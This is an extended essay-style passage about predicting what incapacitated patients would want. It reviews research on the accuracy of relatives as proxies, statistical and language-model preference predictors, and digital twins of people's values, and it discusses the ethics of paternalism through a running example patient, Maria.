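Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices ("surrogate" is the usual American term for a proxy). Their later paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), gives the totals: 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain the patient's life. In one, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and the question is whether doctors should revive her if her heart stops. Proxies predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse.

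A more recent review of dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a similar median accuracy of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. Results ranged from 33% to 100%, and both extremes came from a small trial in which pairs chose between three kinds of care. In the eight pairs who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, every proxy was right. Among the pairs who only heard a description, a third of the proxies were right, about what guessing would achieve with three options.

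Proxies can score highly without knowing the patient well. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs, and the proxies were right 76.5% of the time. The table compares their accuracy in three of the scenarios with what they would have achieved by always giving the patients' most common answer.

| Choice | Proxies' accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
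|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Nearly every patient wanted the drug rather than nothing, so a stranger could have predicted this choice. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, was only 0.18 for this choice and −0.02 in a fourth scenario.

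The patient's hypothetical answer is also an imperfect standard. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that researchers cannot fully validate any method of predicting what an incapacitated person would have wanted. Some patients never recover, and those who do may have changed their minds. Real proxies may also do worse than those in the studies, because they must decide while frightened or grieving.

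### Why relatives get it wrong

Many relatives seem to predict that a patient would want what they would want themselves. Moorman, Hauser and Carr's *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) studied 2,750 married couples in their mid-sixties. Each person imagined having a serious illness with very little chance of survival, and chose between continuing all treatment and stopping treatment that prolonged life. In one version they were in severe, constant pain but mentally intact. In the other they had little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people. People wrongly predicted their spouse's answer 26% of the time in the pain version and 13% in the cognitive impairment version, and their predictions leaned towards their own preferences. Almost all the participants were white and had finished high school, so other groups might do better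 or worse.

Moorman and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may assume that a loved one resembles them, which is often reasonable for a long-married couple. They may also start by imagining what they would want if they were ill, then adjust for how the other person differs. Healthy people are bad at imagining illness, so their mistakes about their own wishes carry over into the prediction.

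Suppose 80% of people would refuse a treatment. A relative who projects her own answer onto the patient, and is no more like the patient than a stranger is, will be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Always answering "refuse" would be right 80% of the time. The overall accuracy in the 2006 review was also 68%, which is compatible with relatives knowing very little about the patient. It doesn't prove that they know nothing, since the scenarios varied and many were less one-sided.

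Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at proxies who had wrongly predicted a seriously ill patient's wishes. The prediction matched what the proxy wanted for the patient for 62.5% of the 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, and for 88.4% of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would choose a longer life over pain relief. Marks and Arkes interpret this as proxies projecting their own wishes onto patients. Some of the proxies' wishes could instead have come from their predictions, because a husband who mistakenly believes that his wife wants resuscitation may want it for her for that reason.

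People can project their own wishes onto a patient without being selfish. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It also suggests that some errors arise because people differ in how willing they are to take risks. A cautious woman might know exactly what her husband values and still misjudge the odds he would accept.

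Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 228 pairs of people with dementia and their relatives. The relatives underestimated how much the patients cared about not being a burden and about who helped with their care. If Maria's brother says she wouldn't mind being looked after, her proxy should remember that relatives tend to err in that direction.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

The 2006 review found that proxies were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had discussed their wishes in advance. Moorman and colleagues found the same among their couples, in a study large enough to detect fairly small differences.

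Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite five studies in which planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one study of 300 patient-proxy pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the two had talked in detail about end-of-life care. That would be, for example, 74% accuracy instead of 60%. But families who talk in detail may also be closer or better informed, so the conversations may not have caused all of the difference.

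Experiments on whether discussion helps have had mixed results. Moorman and colleagues cite one in which it produced no improvement, and another in which conversations led by a health professional shortly before major surgery did help. Those conversations may have helped because the patients faced a particular operation and could discuss its likely outcomes. A general remark, such as never wanting to be "a vegetable", rules out very little.

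Discussion does seem to make proxies more confident. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, summarises earlier evidence that discussion mainly makes proxies less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes research on African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of proxies shared the patient's goals for end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with the proxies' confidence. If Maria's brother is certain about what she wanted, her proxy should ask him what she said, when she said it and what she was responding to.

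### Predicting from what other patients want

Relatives often predict a patient's wishes no better than the most common answer does, so some researchers have proposed using that answer. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 patients aged 65 or over, and the proxies they had chosen, about four treatments in nine illnesses. The proxies predicted the patients' choices no more accurately than a model that predicted whatever most patients wanted.

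In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) questioned patients and proxies three times over two years. This time the model beat the proxies, even when it used the patients' original answers and the proxies were predicting current ones. Adding details such as age and gender did not change that result. However, the original model covered only the 27 of 36 combinations of treatment and illness in which preferences met a threshold. Relatives might have more of an advantage where patients are more evenly divided. The model also needed updating, because the majority view on several items had moved towards refusing treatment.

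Shalowitz and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, based on opinion polls. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than the proxies in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to count the rule as predicting refusal when the odds were described vaguely, for example as "unlikely".

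A Swiss team has since trained machine learning models on data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped (Starke and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*). One model used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time, about as accurate as proxies in other studies.

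Two methods with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients would refuse a treatment. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about those 800 and wrong about the other 200. Relatives who are right about 660 of the 800 and 140 of the 200 are also 80% accurate, but they are far better at predicting the minority's wishes. When a proxy has reason to think a patient is unusual, as Maria's does, the relatives' overall accuracy understates how useful their predictions are.

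The rule based on polls would predict that Maria would accept treatment that left her able to think and talk, however dependent she became. But *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as no better than death, so a rule that took dependence into account might predict that she would refuse. The proxy's evidence that most people like Maria accept treatment is useful only if those patients faced similar dependence as well as a similar illness.

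### How much weight to give Maria's own reports

The proxy can combine what Maria said with what other people want. Suppose each of her reports equals her real value plus random noise, and the proxy wants to make the average squared error as small as possible. The best estimate is then

estimate = *λ* × (average of her own reports) + (1 − *λ*) × (population mean),

where *λ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

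Here *τ*² is the real variation between people, *σ*² is the noise in one report, and *n* is the number of reports. When people really differ more, *λ* is larger and Maria's own reports receive more weight. More reports also increase *λ*, because their random errors tend to cancel out.

Suppose people rate independence 5 out of 10 on average, while Maria's two ratings average 9. The table uses a noise variance of *σ*² = 2 for each report.

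| Real variation (*τ*²) | Weight on Maria's reports (*λ*) | Best estimate for Maria | Squared error: population mean only | Squared error: her reports only | Squared error: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The dispute about universal values is partly about the size of *τ*², in the first column. If everyone had the same priorities, *τ*² would be zero and the proxy should ignore Maria's ratings, since anything unusual in them would be noise. If people differ greatly, the population mean is almost useless once she has given her ratings. In the top row, a stranger who knows only the average is more accurate than someone who relies entirely on Maria's ratings. In the bottom row, the stranger's squared error is four times that of the person who relies on her ratings.

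Surveys suggest that people within a country differ considerably in their values, but questionnaires are also noisy. If two questionnaires measure the same value equally well, the correlation between them equals *λ*, the weight to give a single report. Israeli students' scores on two of Schwartz's questionnaires correlated only moderately, which suggests giving roughly half the weight to a person's score on one questionnaire and the other half to the population mean.

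The proxy can also use the mean of a narrower group, such as women of Maria's age who have cared for their parents. If people in this group are more alike, *τ*² is smaller and the proxy should give the group mean more weight than the national mean. But the group mean is reliable only if enough members have been surveyed, and nobody has done a large survey of, for example, women who turned down a job abroad.

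The formula assumes that Maria's errors are random. If her picture of dependence was always too bleak, every report may overstate how much she would value independence after learning what her care would be like. Suppose this adds 2 points to each report, and *τ*² is 1. With two reports, *λ* is 0.5 and the bias makes the estimate 1 point too high on average. With eight, *λ* rises to 0.8 and the error grows to 1.6 points, because the proxy gives more weight to reports that share the same bias.

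A proxy who suspects such a bias can treat its likely size as extra noise that does not shrink as *n* grows, which limits how large *λ* can be. Other people's reports will help only if those people don't make the same mistake. If most healthy people imagine dependence as worse than it is, the population mean is biased too, and the proxy would learn more from people who have lived with dependence.

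### Whether a group average respects the individual

Even an accurate statistical prediction may seem the wrong way to decide for someone. Earp and colleagues describe critics who object that statistics about a demographic group cannot respect a patient's former autonomy, because such statistics leave out her values and her reasons for them. Suppose one proxy refuses treatment for Maria because 90% of women her age would refuse it, and another refuses because Maria once said she could not bear to be washed by a stranger. Both proxies make the same decision, but only the second has tried to follow Maria's thinking.

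This is a good reason not to use group averages alone when better evidence exists, but a weaker reason to ignore them. A relative who projects her own wishes isn't following Maria's thinking either, although her prediction may feel more personal because she loves Maria. And if the average makes the prediction more accurate, leaving it out means more patients receive treatment they would have refused, or die without treatment they would have wanted. The formula avoids the worst version of the problem because it gives Maria's own statements more weight as they become more numerous and reliable. Earp and colleagues propose going further by training a language model on data about the individual patient.

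Shalowitz and colleagues suggest several ways to use a statistical prediction. Doctors could show it to the family and let them decide, doctors could follow it instead of consulting the family, or people could state in advance which approach they would prefer. Showing it to the family seems safest, because relatives may know something that the database lacks, such as a promise or a religious conversion. Seeing the prediction could also ease their burden of guessing alone.

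*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not have used one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Many interviewees thought proxies should control how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

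### How closely patients want proxies to follow their wishes

All these comparisons measure accuracy, but many patients want their proxy to have some freedom to override their instructions. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients to imagine that they had developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They asked how much leeway doctors and proxies should have to override the patient's instructions about dialysis if that would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent said none, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

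In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues used two large studies of hospital patients to ask more directly whether, if the patients could no longer decide, doctors should follow their stated preferences about resuscitation or leave the decision to their family and doctor. In the two groups, 71% and 78% preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor.

Patients may say this because they assume their relatives know what they want, and might reconsider if they learned how often relatives are wrong. Some evidence from research on consent to medical studies suggests that reflection does not remove the wish to give leeway. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* reports that people who took part in an organised deliberation were more willing than a comparison group to let a future proxy depart from their stated wishes about some kinds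 of study. A month later, 71% of them would still allow this for a risky gene transfer trial.

A patient may also want to leave the decision to her family to spare them the guilt of carrying out a decision they hate, or because she believes they will understand the circumstances better than she could in advance. If Maria felt this way, letting her brother decide would itself respect her wishes, even if a computer could predict her choice of treatment more accurately. Her proxy should ask those who knew her whether she ever said whom she trusted to decide, and how strictly she expected that person to follow her stated wishes. If she never said, the surveys are a reason to give her family some discretion, but a fairly weak one, because a large minority of patients wanted to give none.

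## Language models that infer one person's values

Maria probably left years of emails and messages, far more than her proxy could read before the doctors need an answer. A language model could read all of them and estimate what she would have wanted. Its estimate might be as accurate as a statistical rule's, without treating her as an average member of a group. But when researchers test models on people who can still answer for themselves, the models mostly predict what people in general would say.

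### Predicting a person's answers from her other answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the questions of the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death" and recorded which statements each of about 93,000 respondents had chosen. They gave language models up to 200 statements from each of 800 respondents and had the models predict that respondent's answers to 39 other questions. The table compares two of the models with simpler methods.

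| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 200 statements | 64.7% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the respondents most like the person | 73.7% |

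All ten models in the study, none newer than 2024, scored between 55% and 65%. Demographic facts helped GPT-4o almost as much as 50 statements did. But its accuracy kept rising with more statements, and adding demographic facts to the statements made little difference.

The best model did no better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. The two may have been right about different people, so the model could still be more useful for someone unusual. The last row shows that the statements contained information the models missed. To get that result, Jiang and colleagues took the majority view among the respondents who had agreed with the person most often. A small model they trained on other respondents' answers did about equally well. Both methods learn from a large population which opinions tend to go together, so they work only if people who agree about many things usually agree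 about the next one too.

### Digital twins

Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a digital twin. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer a standard social survey as each person would. They reported a normalised accuracy of 85%, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when repeating the survey two weeks later. For example, if a woman gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions both times and her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

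The adjustment is fair, because nobody can predict answers that change at random. But it also raises the scores of predictions that use no information about the person. If the most common answer to each question matches the woman's on 60 of her 100 questions, someone who knows nothing about her would score 75% after the adjustment by always guessing it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. About 2,000 Americans had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Digital twins built from these answers had reached a normalised accuracy of 88% on other questions from the same project. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular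 job.

In the results below, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguished people who gave high answers to a question from people who gave low ones.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
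| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the 500 answers were better at telling people apart than twins given only 14 demographic facts, but hardly any more accurate. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still a point off each time. Even the improved correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for only about 4% of the differences between people.

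The twins' errors also followed a pattern. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they were correct on factual questions that people got wrong. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

### What is distinctive about a person

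Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can look accurate while capturing little about the person. They divide an answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's leaning on this question + noise.

Suppose people rate their willingness to accept daily help at 6 out of 10 on average. Maria usually gives ratings 1 point higher than other people do, but she leans 4 points lower on this question. She also happens to answer half a point higher than usual that day, so her answer is 6 + 1 − 4 + 0.5 = 3.5. A twin that predicts 6 for everyone will be too high by 2.5 points for Maria but close for most people.

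Ahn and colleagues applied this to four sets of data, including those from the 19 studies. In all four, the average human answer predicted a person's answer more accurately than the model did. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because nobody knows the average answer to a new question. But after the researchers removed the averages, the models explained only 2% to 11% of the remaining differences between people.

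Most of what the models missed was stable differences between people. In one of the datasets, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and about 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable. Of those 61 percentage points, 55 came from people's leanings on particular questions and only 6 from their general tendencies. The model recovered about a tenth of the stable leanings, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. So if Maria had once answered a question about this treatment, that one answer would probably be more useful to her proxy than a twin built from 500 answers about other things.

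A simple statistical model did two to three times as well as the language models when it could also learn from other people's answers to the same question, so the descriptions contained information that the language models did not use. The language models' poor results therefore don't show that people are too idiosyncratic to predict from a general description. Still, the statistical model explained at most about a quarter of what was stable in people's answers. The questions were also more about judgement and policies than about basic values, and basic values may be easier to predict.

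Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins in the 19 studies, though stronger models have appeared since. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality questionnaire results and found clear success only for certain traits and models, mainly GPT-4. It likewise concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals.

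### Being convinced and being right

A model's account of Maria's values could persuade her proxy even if it was inaccurate. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and was not instructed to ask about values. A language model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire.

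The model's scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. Its answers matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random answers from both would have given 17% and 44%. Part of the correlation may come from the ranking of values that most people share, since a model that assumed everyone valued kindness above power would do fairly well without reading any messages.

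The next table, which includes kappa for agreement beyond chance, shows why being close is not enough.

| Value | Predictions within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction: freedom of action | 73% | 0.32 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction: freedom of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

Three-quarters of the predictions about freedom of thought were within a point of participants' own ratings, yet agreement was no better than chance. This is probably because most participants rated this value similarly, so the same guess was close for nearly everyone but did not distinguish those who cared most about it.

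The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Self-direction includes independence, so a model with the same bias might predict that Maria would refuse treatment even if nothing in her messages particularly suggested it.

Another error was to treat unmentioned values as unimportant. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had not come up. In another case, the model cited a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that a man did not care about wealth. Maria may have written little about dependence because she was healthy, even if it mattered to her.

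Thirteen of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But when all 20 compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. Participants also rated how much a model's answers were like them. On average, they gave 4.8 to 5.0 out of 6 to answers that drew on their conversations, and 3.4 to 3.7 to answers that used random values. Some said the answers that used random values were general enough to fit almost anyone.

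The model's explanations may have convinced people too. The man who cared about his country's security read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about it, and agreed. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have accepted the explanation because it was fluent, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. Other participants realised they had misread the questionnaire, so the model's answer was sometimes the better one.

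Readers can also disagree about which values a message expresses. For *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate which of Schwartz's values they saw in posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for equality in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

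The researchers then adjusted a model to each person using 25 sample ratings. The model predicted that person's ratings better than other people's ratings did. This is a success at individual prediction, but the model predicted how someone would interpret a post, not what that person valued. For example, if Maria wrote that she was managing fine on her own, her brother might see pride in her independence, while a friend might see loneliness.

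### Fitting advice to a value profile

A model can also use a person's values without trying to predict her choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to make a model's advice reflect the priorities of the person asking. They selected 152 profiles that were as different from one another as possible from the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans. They also had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict.

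For each dilemma, their method gives every value a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies it by *u*, the person's score for that value relative to her own average. The two values with the highest products guide the advice. Suppose Maria asks whether to accept daily help. Freedom of action has a *u* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1, so its product is 0.8. Caring about people close to her has a *u* of 0.9 but an *r* of only 0.5, so its product is 0.45. If these are the two highest products, the model receives both values, along with up to two relevant ones that matter less to her.

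Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this with two ways of changing the model itself. One, activation steering, adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity. The other trains a small add-on for each value so that the model favours answers expressing it. A second language model rated which values the advice expressed, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the person's profile.

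| How the researchers personalised the advice | Correlation with the person's values | Quality of reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Selected values and add-on training | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Demographic facts made almost no difference. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, which suggests that the model was poor at identifying which values mattered in a particular dilemma. The methods worked worst for people who prioritized values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that this is because models are cautious and prosocial by default.

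Human readers noticed much less of a change. The 51 people who rated some of the answers found the selected values only 0.19 points stronger, on a six-point scale, than in advice without personalisation. They saw only advice from the version that gave the model the selected values without changing the model itself, so they might have noticed more with the stronger methods.

The method also takes Maria's questionnaire answers as given, so if she was mistaken about what dependence involves, the advice would be based on that mistake. Advice that reflected her concern for her family could still favour either choice.

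### A predictor trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, a model of an individual patient that would learn from material such as her past treatment decisions and her writing. They intend it to meet the objection that predictions based on group statistics leave out her values and reasons.

It would meet that objection only if its predictions depended on the personal material. The digital twins had hundreds of a person's answers and still stayed close to the average. If a predictor for Maria did the same, her family might think they were hearing her views when they were mostly hearing other people's.

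Maria's writing could mislead even a model that made full use of it. People present themselves differently to employers, parents and friends, and they rarely write about life-sustaining treatment. Old letters may express values the writer has since given up. Privacy is another objection, because Maria might not have wanted a hospital to read her messages, which would contain other people's secrets as well as her own.

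A model can also produce a plausible reason for almost any prediction. If its explanation was that Maria would refuse because she hated being a burden, her proxy couldn't tell from that alone whether this reason had influenced the prediction at all.

The evidence on whether such a predictor would work is mostly indirect. The Swiss models that predicted resuscitation choices about as well as relatives do had learned from survey data, not from years of personal writing. Ahn and colleagues found that further training on human answers made two models worse at capturing individual leanings, but those models had learned from many people at once. More encouragingly, one model captured far more of people's leanings on questions about support for particular policies than on other questions, possibly because its descriptions of people contained related information. If so, one conversation with a doctor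 about daily care could be more informative than thousands of emails about other things.

A direct test would use patients who can still answer. Researchers could give a model each patient's records and compare how accurately the model's predictions, relatives' predictions and the most common answer match what the patient says. They should report results separately for patients who disagree with the majority, since a personal predictor is supposed to help them.

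### Predicting an answer and knowing what someone would want

Most of these studies treat what people say as the standard a model should match, which is common in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated them as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

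These figures probably overstate how far AI research as a whole relies on preferences. The reviewers chose papers that cited four influential works, which mostly concern learning from human feedback, so the sample was likely to focus on preferences. They also found some papers hard to classify, with pairs of reviewers agreeing 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and only 54% of the time on whether it assumed one basic value or several. But if most researchers don't say what they mean by values, it is hard to tell whether a model that predicts people's answers has learned what the researchers wanted it to learn.

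A perfect digital twin would reproduce Maria's mistakes. If she would refuse treatment because she wrongly imagined lying ignored on a ward, her twin would refuse it too. Her proxy could ask for a better-informed twin, but would then need to know which differences from the real Maria were improvements. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested already showed more factual knowledge than the people they imitated, but they also expressed more trust in other people and in hiring by algorithm. A better-informed twin of this kind might therefore express the model's opinions instead of Maria's.

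Researchers could test part of this with data from deliberative polls. They could give a model each participant's first answers and the briefing material, and have it predict who would change their mind and in which direction. If it did better than assuming everyone moves by the average amount, it would have captured something about how individuals respond to reasons. But even if the model correctly predicted that Maria's answer would depend on whether she met contented patients or exhausted carers first, her proxy would still have to decide which answer to follow.

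## When acting on inferred values becomes paternalism

Suppose Maria had signed a form refusing long-term treatment, and her proxy had good evidence that she signed it only because she pictured lying ignored on a ward. The proxy could have her treated anyway and say that she would really have wanted it. That could be respect or paternalism, and predicting her wishes more accurately would not settle which. Doctors, governments and AI systems face the same question whenever they think somebody wants something other than what she asks for.

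### Correcting mistakes and overruling values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for her. Treating Maria against her signed refusal would meet all three conditions. If she had not signed a refusal, it is less clear that treating her would meet them all, because she would have made no decision about treatment to interfere with.

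Even people who object to paternalism usually make an exception for someone who doesn't know what he is doing. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody nearby can warn him, a bystander may hold him back until he understands the danger. Soft paternalists allow this, but they think the bystander must let him go if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

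The philosopher Joel Feinberg held the softer view. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought the criminal law could protect people from themselves only when their choices were less than "substantially voluntary". Much depends on how well someone must understand a choice for it to be voluntary. Most adults' choices qualify if they only have to grasp the main risks, but nobody's do if they need the full information that idealised-preference theories require. Under that stricter standard, a soft paternalist could justify interfering with any choice.

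Another distinction is between weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose, and strong paternalism, which may also correct their ends. In the encyclopedia entry's example, one man jumps out of a window because he expects to float to the ground, and another jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist would restrain only the first man, who is wrong about a fact. A strong paternalist might restrain both. Maria's proxy corrects her means if she was wrong about the ward, but corrects her ends if the proxy decides that she cared too much about independence.

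Some cases involve both a prediction and a value judgment. If Maria refused because she thought it degrading to be washed by strangers, she was partly predicting how she would feel, and patients who live with such care could tell her whether the feeling lasts. But she was also making a judgment about dignity, which she might keep even if she knew she would get used to being washed.

### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

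The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning against acting on what people would want if they were wiser. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) accepts that it can be justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. The coercer claims to know better than they do, but can still admit to overriding their wishes.

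Berlin thinks the danger begins when a coercer says that people already want what he is forcing on them, because each has a "real" self that wants it. He can then ignore everything they say, and even torture them, while claiming to carry out their wishes. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

Extrapolation can easily turn into paternalism. Yudkowsky's description of Fred's "volition" as being for the box with the diamond is harmless, because Fred would be grateful to anyone who told him which box that was. But the same description could apply to a change that Fred would fight for the rest of his life, if a vastly better-informed Fred would have approved of it.

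Extrapolation avoids Berlin's objection if it remains a fallible prediction of what a person would want. A proxy who admits to going against what Maria wrote, because he thinks she misunderstood, still has to justify the interference, whereas calling it "what Maria really wants" makes it seem to need no justification. Yudkowsky's advice not to extrapolate for a friend beyond what the friend would readily agree to also helps, although it works best when the friend can object.

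### Better off "as judged by themselves"

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend presenting choices in ways that steer people towards what is good for them, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, and its aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

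*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives examples that easily meet this standard. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to quit smoking, and finally does because of the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which corrects the route but lets the driver choose the destination.

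Thomas's case is harder. He is seriously ill and doesn't know whether to have an operation. He will have it if his doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing, and he will refuse if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by having it. He would be satisfied with either decision, so the doctor can't use Thomas's own judgment to decide which way to steer him.

The economist Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the critique of the "inner rational agent", argues that planners then have to supply the judgment themselves. They try to work out what Thomas would choose if he made no errors, but Sugden sees no psychological basis for assuming that Thomas has such a hidden preference.

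Sunstein accepts that in such cases planners must consider people's welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people usually choose. But he thinks the standard still limits what planners can do. If an employer rearranged a cafeteria to steer staff towards salad and they disliked the salad, the nudge would fail the standard. He adds that the standard was meant to restrict paternalism, which he and Thaler openly embrace, not to avoid it.

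Sugden replies that Thomas's satisfaction may not last. If he read a medical website that emphasised the risks just before the operation, he might wish he had refused, and the planner would again have to decide which of his judgments to accept. Sunstein has a good defence of nudging Luke and Ted, but he largely concedes the point about Thomas, who is more like a patient facing a difficult treatment decision.

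They also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had a problem with self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life, and that it began by saying many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who choose to restrain themselves. He cites a betting company with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or one for every 900 users. That suggests fewer people are like Ted, although many of the other users may have had no trouble controlling their gambling.

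Telling people about a nudge doesn't necessarily weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much when researchers told them it had been chosen because defaults usually work. Disclosure means the nudge is no longer secret, but people's choices may still depend on the default. If "refuse treatment" had already been ticked on Maria's form when she signed it, her signature would be weaker evidence of what she wanted than if she had ticked it herself.

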